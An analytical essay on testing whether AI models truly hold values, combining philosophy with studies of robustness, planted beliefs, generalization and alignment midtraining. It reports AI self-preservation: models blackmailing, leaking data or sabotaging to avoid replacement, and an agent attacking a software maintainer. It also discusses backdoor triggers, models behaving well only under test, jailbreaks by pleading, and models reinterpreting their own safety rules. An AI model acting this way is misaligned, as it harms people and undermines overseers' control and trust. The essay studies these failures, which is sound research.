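A score of 0.95 is an average over the edits the investigator happened to try. The man who wants the savings keeps what works and changes what doesn't, so the relevant figure against him is closer to the worst case, which is bad for most systems. Moore and Gottlieb's slides include an example in which changes too small for a person to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. People can see that it is still a panda, but they have weak points of their own, which swindlers exploit.

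If nearly every system has some edit that breaks it, finding one is weak evidence about depth. It is more useful to know how hard the edit was to find and what kind it was. If a string of meaningless characters makes an assistant write the letters, the string has exposed a flaw in how the network processes text, perhaps one unrelated to pensioners. If a story about an eviction does it, the assistant has given the man's troubles too much weight. Both are safety failures, but only the second is evidence about what the assistant weighs and how.

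Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, shows how much the kind of edit can matter. Golsefid turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, using seven families of edits, most of them graded in five levels of severity. Six families, such as paraphrase, typing errors and added background, left the right answer unchanged. The seventh made the question unanswerable, and a good model should say so. A model "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. For a model that began at 95%, that means falling below 76%.

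The four models, which included o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, were not recent. The performance of all four collapsed when the request contained conflicting instructions, although the stronger ones handled paraphrase and format changes well. GPT-4o mini failed when the problem came with extra context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. In the seventh family, all the models did badly on questions with an impossible premise and worked out an answer anyway, although they reliably noticed when essential information was missing. The method relies on agreed answers, which mathematics problems have, so it is harder to apply to moral cases. But if invariance varies this much between kinds of edit even when nobody disputes the answers, a moral test that averages results for paraphrases and pleading would probably hide important differences between them.

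### Dispositions that a test can miss

A wine glass packed in foam won't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. The philosopher Mark Johnston called this masking in 1992. It is a problem for the simple view that being fragile just means that a thing would break if struck, because the foam prevents the break without changing the glass. A value is also a disposition, so something could mask it. The seminary students who hurried past the man in the doorway may have been compassionate people whose lateness masked their compassion.

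One failure under pressure therefore doesn't prove that an assistant lacks a value. But if the assistant writes the letters after the man describes his eviction, a defender may reply that his story masked its concern for the pensioner, and it seems that any failure could be explained the same way.

A claim that a value is masked needs evidence that something is interfering with its expression. Huang's results are a good example of such evidence, because the steady stance reappeared in ratings and ordinary sentences once the yes/no format was removed, and the same format distorted answers across dilemmas that had little else in common. A string of meaningless characters would be a plausible mask if it also ruined the assistant's arithmetic. The eviction story is a much less plausible one. If it overrides only the concern for the victim and leaves everything else intact, the simplest explanation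 is that the concern is weak.

It also matters how often the masking conditions occur. We know that the glass is fragile partly because glasses usually aren't packed in foam. An assistant that talks to millions of strangers will regularly meet pleading, lying and urgency, so a concern that disappears under all of them could hardly count as a value, and it would not protect a pensioner from a polite swindler who uses them.

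A system can also pass a counterfactual test without having the disposition being tested. David Lewis imagined a person who hates Styrofoam and tears apart any Styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck but isn't fragile. Similarly, an assistant may pass a test because a filter in front of the model makes all the right refusals. C. B. Martin described a device that detects when something is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. Testing the wire would suggest that it had been live all along. A model that recognized tests and was careful only during them would likewise seem careful all the time.

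### Holding a belief or playing a part

Researchers have a similar problem with beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deeply a model believes a false fact planted in it. It tests generality (whether the model uses the fact when reasoning about something else), robustness (whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument), and whether the network represents the fact internally as it represents genuine knowledge. One planted fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

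Researchers planted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama by three methods. When they stated a fact in the model's instructions, the model used it in estimates that depended on it, but often abandoned it when asked to criticize a text containing it or when another model argued against it. Directly editing selected parameters mostly failed even on the estimates. Training the model on invented documents that took the fact for granted worked best, and the planted facts often survived both reasoning and argument. A different model given the same kind of training still asserted the planted figure of 450°F after writing nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Even with this training, models still easily gave up facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as a false law of gravity.

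A believer should be robust in this sense but should also yield to good arguments. The planted facts were false, so the opposing model was arguing for the truth, and someone who had honestly learned a wrong baking temperature ought to be persuaded. A believer who never yields has high invariance and low sensitivity, like the filter that always refuses. To avoid rewarding stubbornness, a test would need both good and bad arguments.

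A deeper objection is that none of these behaviors can distinguish a model that believes the fact from one that is playing someone who believes it. Language models are good at playing characters. A model playing a baker from a country with very hot ovens would use 450°F in its budget and, if it played the part well, would defend the figure in an argument and in its written reasoning. Similarly, an assistant playing a character who cares about pensioners would decline the letters under many wordings and agree to the fraud class.

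Slocum and colleagues' internal measure partly answers this objection. They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the network's activity. Ordinary classifiers labeled the planted facts as true, whether the researchers had planted them with instructions or invented documents. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained classifiers to separate them. These classifiers identified most of the false facts they hadn't been trained on. The exceptions were some of the most plausible ones, about events close to the end of the model's training data. So the network usually kept some information that distinguished the planted falsehoods. That fits a model playing a part, but it also fits one that believes something at odds with everything else it has learned. People may likewise sincerely hold beliefs about their own talents that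 don't fit the rest of what they know.

We can see how a human actor behaves once the play is over. The nearest equivalent for a model is to change its role and see which behavior persists. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a story had another name, which suggests that some of its good conduct belonged to the character of Claude. An investigator could add such changes to the irrelevant edits, testing whether the assistant still protects the pensioner when it speaks as a pirate or a rival company's chatbot. But a request to play a swindler may be legitimate, for instance in a training exercise for bank staff, so not every departure from character is a failure. If an assistant's concern for the pensioner survived every role that anyone could give it, no conversation could show whether it had the value or was permanently playing a part, and she would have no reason to care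 about the difference.

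## Novel cases as a test

If an assistant has a value, its good conduct should extend to kinds of request that its training never included, not just to small variations on cases it already handles. Suppose developers trained it to refuse to write fraudulent letters and emails, and someone then asks it to design a web page on which the button marked "Cancel my subscription" renews the subscription for two years. The request doesn't involve a letter and needn't contain a word like "trick", but the button will deceive customers and lose them money. An assistant that treats deception as a reason to refuse should object to the page, while one that has only learned triggers for fraudulent letters will probably build it.

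To score this test, called novel-case generalization, an investigator has to know what the value requires in a case nobody has considered. A philosophical argument casts doubt on whether anything in the past can determine that.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke published the argument in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus":

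$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kripke's skeptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, an operation that matches addition on every sum you have done but gives 5 for this new one. If so, you should have said 5. Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but it isn't logically impossible, so if you did mean addition, some fact about you ought to rule out quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that you can't find this fact even if the skeptic grants you a perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind. It doesn't help to say that you learned a general instruction, such as "put the two heaps together and count", because the skeptic can interpret "count" just as oddly.

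The number 57 is arbitrary, since the operation could change at any point beyond the sums you have done. The same reasoning applies to the assistant that checks for 12 warning signs. If a tester has tried 4,000 of the 4,096 kinds of request, each of the other 96 could get either response, so 2⁹⁶ rules, or about 8 × 10²⁸, fit the results. Nobody can list all real requests, so for those the number of rules that fit has no limit.

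An assistant that follows the rule "do not deceive, except in cases unlike those seen" will have the same perfect record as one that follows "do not deceive", both in training and on any test that resembles training. Testing it on the cancellation page and then correcting it only narrows the exception, because that page becomes one of the cases seen. The exception matters, even though it sounds contrived, because the man who wants the pensioner's savings is looking for a case it covers. Someone can also create an exception on purpose. Researchers have trained a model to give harmful answers when a request contains a secret phrase, and an investigator who doesn't know the phrase could test such a model for years without finding it.

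Kripke asks what makes it true, even now, that you mean one operation rather than the other. This is different from the ordinary worry that the future may not resemble the past. The pensioner's family has mostly the ordinary worry, about whether the assistant will keep refusing. The investigator who marks a new response as right or wrong also needs an answer to Kripke's question.

### Addition beyond the trained length

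*Machines of Meaning* (2024) used the example of quus to warn against confusing a formal model of language with language itself. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus argument to how researchers test language models. A model's training data corresponds to your past sums. Success on some new cases only adds to that record, so it doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule.

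Addition is a convenient illustration because its rule stays the same for longer numbers. The researchers fine-tuned each of six small models on sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table leaves out two older models that got only about a third of the sums right even at the trained lengths.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | Correct 1–2 digits beyond | Correct 3–4 digits beyond |
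|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, with help aligning digits | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Lucie added numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly, then got about six out of seven sums wrong when the numbers had 31 or 32. A person who can add 30-digit numbers on paper can use the same method for 32 digits, though they may make slightly more mistakes. Lucie behaved more as if it had learned to add only in cases like those it had seen. The alignment help given to Qwen3 marked which column each digit belonged to but included no procedure for carrying, and it greatly improved the results on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues take this to mean that the extra structure constrained how the model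 extended its examples, which the examples alone had not done. They concede that the test mixes two abilities, reading longer numbers and adding them.

Their second experiment separates finding a rule from applying it. They gave 214 pairs of school mathematics problems to ten open models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that sells ceramic parts.

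On ordinary numbers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly about equally often (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to use their own formula, Qwen3-32B still succeeded 86.9% of the time, but Qwen3-8B only 72.0%. With the largest number in each problem raised to 13 digits, Llama 3.1 70B still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time, but its correct answers fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had found the right formula, it applied the formula correctly to 181 with ordinary numbers and 90 with the large ones.

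Some of this is difficulty with long arithmetic. Qwen3-32B did hardly better on the large numbers (45.3%, against 43.5%) when it was given the labeled quantities and didn't have to go through a formula of its own. The Qwen models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models that reason at length or use a calculator. A more surprising result came when the researchers gave the models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked them to record every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but its recorded steps were correct in only 24 of those 90, so it usually reached the right answer by some route other than the one it wrote down.

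An investigator could divide up a test of values in the same way, asking whether the assistant can explain what was wrong with the fraudulent letters, whether it recognizes the same wrong in the cancellation page, and, if so, whether it refuses to build the page. GPT-5 named the harm in a scam and then wrote the emails, so it passed the first step and failed the last. Separating the steps helps to locate a failure, but it doesn't answer Kripke, since each step also gets only finitely many trials, and a formula needs interpreting as much as the word "plus" does.

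### What could settle the rule

One reply to Kripke is that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer 125. This reply matters here because the working definition also treats a value as a disposition.

Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so quus and plus could give different answers for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star even though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be taken there without changing, while someone who could add numbers of any length would need a brain so large that she would no longer be human. A neural network largely avoids this problem because it accepts only a limited length of text and its parameters stay the same once training has stopped. It therefore has a definite probability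 of refusing each request it could receive, including those nobody will send.

Kripke's objection from error is harder to avoid. A woman who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus," then 28 is correct. The same problem arises with GPT-5, which declined to write scam emails until a reporter said "Please help." If the model's rule is whatever it is disposed to do, then its rule was to refuse unless someone pleads, and it followed that rule. To call the emails a failure, we need a standard that doesn't come from the model's behavior.

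Jared Warren suggested in 2020 that only the answers people give in normal conditions should count, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or drugged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that no description of normal conditions could exclude every operation like quus without mentioning what the person means. Users who plead and lie are also part of normal conditions for an assistant that talks to the public, so its answers to them would still count.

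Kripke's own answer was that nothing inside one person determines what she means. We say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and her mistakes aren't bizarre. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that attributing meaning involves a speech community whose members respond uniformly. This may only move the problem, since a critic can ask what determines the community's rule. But it gives the investigator a usable standard from outside the model. People can argue about whether a misleading button counts as deception and mostly come to agree. An assistant that disagrees with nearly all of them has probably extended the value wrongly.

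Barman and colleagues point out that this answer fits people better than models, because other people go on correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed set of past judgments. This contrast is a little too strong for assistants in daily use, since users complain and developers retrain. But the swindler has no reason to correct an assistant that helps him. They also note that agreement with the community determines which answers are right but doesn't show what ability produces them. An assistant with a long list of triggers could agree with everybody for a long time.

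The remaining reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "otherwise". Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that you know what you mean without comparing hypotheses about your past sums. That is a good objection when the question is about yourself, but someone studying a network has to infer its rule from the outside, as a scientist infers a law, and can reasonably start with the simplest rule that fits. There is also some evidence that training favors compact rules, as when networks that grokked arithmetic stopped relying on memorization.

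Simplicity is a good reason to set aside a rule like "do not deceive, except on the third Tuesday of the month". It is a weaker reason to rule out triggers, because "refuse when the word 'trick' appears" is simpler than any rule about deception. Which rule is simpler also depends on what the network already represents. So when a value and a surface feature fit the same examples, researchers have to test which one models tend to learn.

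### What models infer from a person's choices

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with their Deep Value Benchmark, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. In one example, a lawyer's office repeatedly chooses an AI tool that takes care to avoid harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few. The model then has to predict the office's choice between a tool that avoids harm and sends few updates and one that corrects errors and sends many. If it predicts the first, it has followed the value, avoiding harm, and if it predicts the second, it has followed the surface feature, frequent updates.

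The researchers used 11 values, six of them adapted from Ross's duties and five from a standard psychological theory of values. They combined these with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address, in eight settings that included health care, finance and law. Each model answered up to 12,000 questions, each preceded by 5, 20 or 40 past choices.

All nine models followed the value less than half the time. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers either asked the models to explain briefly before answering or told them to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences. The table shows how often each model then followed the value.

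| Model | Explanation first | Usual question | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
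| All models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the differences averaged only 0.07. The kind of value mattered more. The models followed respect for tradition 51% of the time and concern for everyone's welfare 42% of the time, while honesty and self-improvement were among the values they followed least. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

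The number of past choices made almost no difference: the scores were 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. This is what we should expect. Let V be the hypothesis that the user cares about avoiding harm, S the hypothesis that the user likes frequent updates, and d₁ to dₙ the past choices. Since both hypotheses predict every past choice equally well,

$$\frac{P(V\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(S\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(S)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid V)}{P(d_i\mid S)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(S)}$$

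and forty choices are no more informative than five. The score therefore measures which hypothesis a model favored before it saw any choices. Like the sums that fit both plus and quus, the record can't show that a model chose wrongly.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable. In the example, an office might well care more about how often a tool interrupts people than about whether it prevents new errors or corrects old ones. The models instructed to follow the underlying value are better evidence of a weakness, because their question had a right answer and they still scored 0.33. When told which value a user preferred, models picked the matching option 95% of the time, so their difficulty was in working out the value from the choices.

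In the study, 28 people read definitions and examples, then rated whether pairs of options differed in a deep value or a shallow preference. Excluding undecided ratings, they agreed with the researchers' classification 70% of the time. Agreement rose to 91% when the researchers counted only the surface features that they went on to use, but some rise was inevitable because they had chosen those features partly for their shallow ratings. A second group was told which value a user preferred and picked the matching option 91% of the time. A third group matched options to descriptions of their value and surface feature 98% of the time. None of these people did the models' main task of predicting a choice from past choices alone, so the benchmark has no human score to compare with 0.30. People might also score below one half.

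The models were predicting what somebody else would want, so their accuracy doesn't measure their own values. An assistant could misread the office's preferences every time and still refuse to defraud anyone, and a successful swindler may be very good at inferring what the pensioner cares about. To test a model's own values with novel cases, researchers have to train it on cases where the value and the surface feature occur together, then test it on cases where they don't, as the cheese-preference experiment did.

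### How new a case is

Whether a case counts as new depends on how we measure similarity. The cancellation page differs from the fraudulent letters in format and vocabulary but has a similar purpose. Philosophers make the general point with the invented word "grue", which applies to a thing that is green before a certain date and blue afterward. Someone who sorted things by whether they were grue would say that a leaf that stayed green after that date had changed.

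For addition, the number of digits is an obvious measure of how far a test goes beyond the training data, and the results in the table show how much this distance matters. Barman and colleagues suspect that many tests of unfamiliar cases stay too close to the training data to reveal a collapse in performance. Distance is harder to measure for requests to an assistant, because there is no obvious measure and the one people would naturally use may not suit a network.

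Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for a better one. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how far each copy moved toward or away from 66 values. If a is the original model's score on some other value, between 0 and 1, and a′ is the score after training, the amount that carried over is

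$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap.

The researchers then tried to predict these amounts before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The best methods used the network's internal activity and reached 0.45. One of them took the difference in activity between replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it, then compared the differences for the two values. No symmetric measure of similarity could have done much better than 0.89.

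Two values that sound alike to us may have little to do with each other in a network, and training on one may affect another that sounds unrelated. An investigator who picks novel cases by reading them could easily choose cases that are familiar to the network or miss novel ones. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But the similarities that Liu and colleagues computed agreed closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so an investigator may not need a completely different measure for every network.

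The network's own measure of similarity has a drawback for testing values. If a network represented deception as such, the cancellation page would lie close to the fraudulent letters by that measure and so wouldn't count as a novel case. For a network that lacked the value, the page would be much more novel. The same request would then count as a hard test only for the assistant without the value. To compare assistants, an investigator needs a measure that is the same for all of them, such as distance from the training examples in wording, format or kind of victim, and should choose it before seeing the results.

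It also matters whether the case is new in a way that bears on the value. Suppose an assistant refuses to write the bank letters in English but writes them in Welsh. The language is new to its refusal training, but the pensioner would lose the same money, so the failure is strong evidence that the assistant lacks concern for her. The cancellation page involves new words, new victims and a new method, so an objection to it would be good evidence of a general rule against deception, though the rule could still have exceptions. Other cases are new because people haven't decided what the value requires. Some people would call it deception if a chatbot told a lonely widower that it had missed him, and others would call it ordinary politeness. An assistant's answer would show how it extends the value, but nobody could yet say the answer was wrong.

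## Training on examples and training on reasons

If values and triggers differ, developers may be able to produce one or the other on purpose. They could train two copies of a network on the same good behavior, give only one copy the reasons for it, and compare the two on requests unlike any in their training. If a network can learn something from reasons that it can't learn from examples, the copy trained without reasons should do worse on those requests however many examples it gets. If a value is only a very long list of triggers, more examples or rules should make that copy do as well as the other.

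Researchers at Anthropic published two experiments along these lines in May 2026. An outside group later repeated part of the work and looked for conditions where it fails.

### The same examples with different explanations

In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical examples, but one copy came to favor affordable things and the other American things. The copies differed in midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which each trained on machine-written documents that explained the cheese preferences by its corresponding motive.

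The cheese examples fit both motives equally well, so they couldn't make one more likely than the other, just as the past choices in the Deep Value Benchmark couldn't. The documents must have done that beforehand. Someone who believes the distinction is real would predict this pattern, since the two copies learned the same behavior but differed in how far and in what direction it spread.

But documents full of warmth toward American products might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever learns anything about cheese. Copies that got the documents without the cheese examples did lean the same way, although less strongly. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated how much more the documents do when the examples follow them:

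$$\Delta=(T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples}})-(T_{\text{documents}}-T_{\text{neither}})$$

Here T is how strongly a model shows the trait after each kind of training. If the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 40% to 60% both with and without the examples, then Δ is 0, and the model has learned patriotism from the documents without connecting it to cream cheese. They measured Δ in six open models.

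| Model | Affordability | Pro-American views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, Gemma's 0.04 is borderline, and the other five could be chance. Llama connected the cheese to America but not to affordability, and Mistral Nemo did the reverse. The outside group couldn't replicate the original exactly because some of the data and scoring code weren't public, and it trained one model per version where Li and colleagues had trained four. Its results still suggest that the effect in the cheese experiment can happen but that developers can't count on it.

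### Agents that learn they are to be replaced

The more practical test concerned what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic cites a case from outside the laboratory in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

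In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent and could prevent its own replacement by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. It had to handle unfamiliar tools and notice the temptation for itself, and behaving well meant accepting the replacement. The midtraining documents explained how fear of termination can spoil judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

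The table compares the misbehavior rates that Li and colleagues reported for two open models with the rates Baines and colleagues found when they retested the same trained models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
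| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The middle row is a strong baseline, modeled on the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The documents improved on it greatly in Qwen2.5 and somewhat in Qwen3. The outside group also retrained the combined version of each model and got similar results, so this finding is better supported than the one about cheese.

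Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to do equally well. At the largest amounts, however, Qwen3 showed almost no misconduct when trained only on examples with written reasoning, and adding the documents made no difference.

The gap closed with more data, which someone who favors a continuum can count as evidence. But the examples that closed it included reasoning, so they also taught reasons. When Qwen3's examples left out the reasoning, the documents reduced the data needed by a factor of about 60, compared with about 10 when the examples included it. The test also can't rule out a remaining gap, because two models that both score near zero may still differ in harder situations.

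### More reasons or more rules

Developers disagree about whether to explain their rules or write more of them. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by midtraining the Qwen models on three documents built around the same five rules. The first gave the rules without explanation, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third was as long as the second but divided each rule into many subrules.

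Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. This is some evidence against the view that good conduct carries over to new situations only through an understanding of reasons. The extra subrules seem to work like extra triggers in the example of the 12 warning signs.

The reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

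In the pensioner's case, an assistant whose only rule is to protect people's savings might accept the man's story that a thief already has access to her account, and write the bank letters believing that this follows the rule. A subrule against posing as a bank would stop those letters, but the man could ask for a fake police letter instead. An assistant that has also learned that the rule exists so people can make informed decisions about their own money can misread it in fewer ways. In this experiment, the models misread the rules less when reasons came with them, although a skeptic about rule-following would say that a reason needs interpreting as much as a rule does.

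### Good answers with and without explanations

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to compare training on good behavior with training on good behavior plus an explanation. On average, the model took the harmful option 22% of the time in three fictional scenarios, where the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime.

The researchers first generated scenarios much like the test and trained the AI on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the decision to people. They removed the instruction before training. The AI's choices in these transcripts were no better than before, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring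 the temptation. After training on these transcripts, misconduct fell to about 3%.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies of the test, good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

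The most surprising result is in the last row, where 3 million tokens of advice conversations had as much effect as 85 million tokens of near-copies. In these conversations, a person describes a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm, and the assistant advises them. The assistant faces no temptation itself and uses no tools.

The difference was larger outside the test. In separate automated audits for many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best, while training on near-copies of the test brought little improvement. Similarly, Anthropic had trained its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies also makes the test less informative, because a good score is then weak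 evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

This is the best evidence that the distinction marks a difference that training can make. It has two weaknesses.

The "reasons" in these datasets are explanations in the reply that a user would read, and the researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning step in all of them. So the training may have taught a habit of writing about ethics before acting, and that text could make a harmful act an unlikely continuation, much as an opening refusal does. Making the trained models act first and explain afterward would help to test this. If the good conduct disappeared, it would have depended on explaining first. Even then, a habit of going through the considerations that bear on a choice would come close to what Millière wants from deliberation, provided the choice followed from them.

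The other weakness is that more than the explanations changed. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution better. Without this step misconduct was 19%, so nearly all of the gain depended on it. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it. A cleaner experiment would train a second model on the same advice, word for word, with the explanations deleted.

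### The name of the character

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. On their account, where its safety training hasn't prepared it, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave, and in science fiction they often behave badly. Training had tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude. The name is therefore an unusual cue, because it seems to evoke a whole character with many dispositions rather than a single response.

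The researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and fiction in which AIs behave well, to change what it expects of AIs in general. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction can also explain why a character makes a choice, which a bare example of good behavior doesn't do. The researchers don't know whether these explanations helped, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

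A model can also learn what the constitution says without adopting its values. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less often. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. One would expect such a gap in a model that knows how Claude is meant to behave but doesn't always behave that way.

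### Knowing a reason and acting on it

Anthropic's models kept the benefit of these documents through further training by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, but that training was also aimed at harmlessness. The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) are less encouraging. Researchers trained versions of a model roughly the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AIs. The AIs chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The researchers then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

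Afterward the models differed as expected on questions close to the documents, and hardly at all on tests of ordinary conversation or work as an agent. The good examples reduced blackmail, but the model trained on badly behaved AIs did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made the subject of AI conduct more prominent. This work came before the two Anthropic studies and used stories instead of a developer's own explanations, so it doesn't contradict them, though it shows that ordinary training for ability can erase what a model learned earlier.

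Baines and colleagues tested whether a network follows rules it knows only from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described an AI that follows a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew on grounds of fairness, such as who has had the fewest voyages that year. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of five of the charter's seven deciding rules, which it learned perfectly. On the other two, the larger model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never trained on the charter documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

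The documents helped, but much of the gap remained. When the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models, so part of what looked like learning from explanation had been learning from examples.

The charter is a fairly arbitrary procedure, and nobody could work out its sixth rule from the other five, so this experiment tests memory more than it tests a grasp of reasons. The same is true of the group's second experiment, on an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. Still, fine-tuning the largest model on four of those rules raised its use of them from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. Practice on some rules seems to have crowded out the ones the model only knew about.

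Writing from inside Anthropic seven months after the two May studies, Lindsey (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because Anthropic had already applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every commercial model since Opus 4.5.

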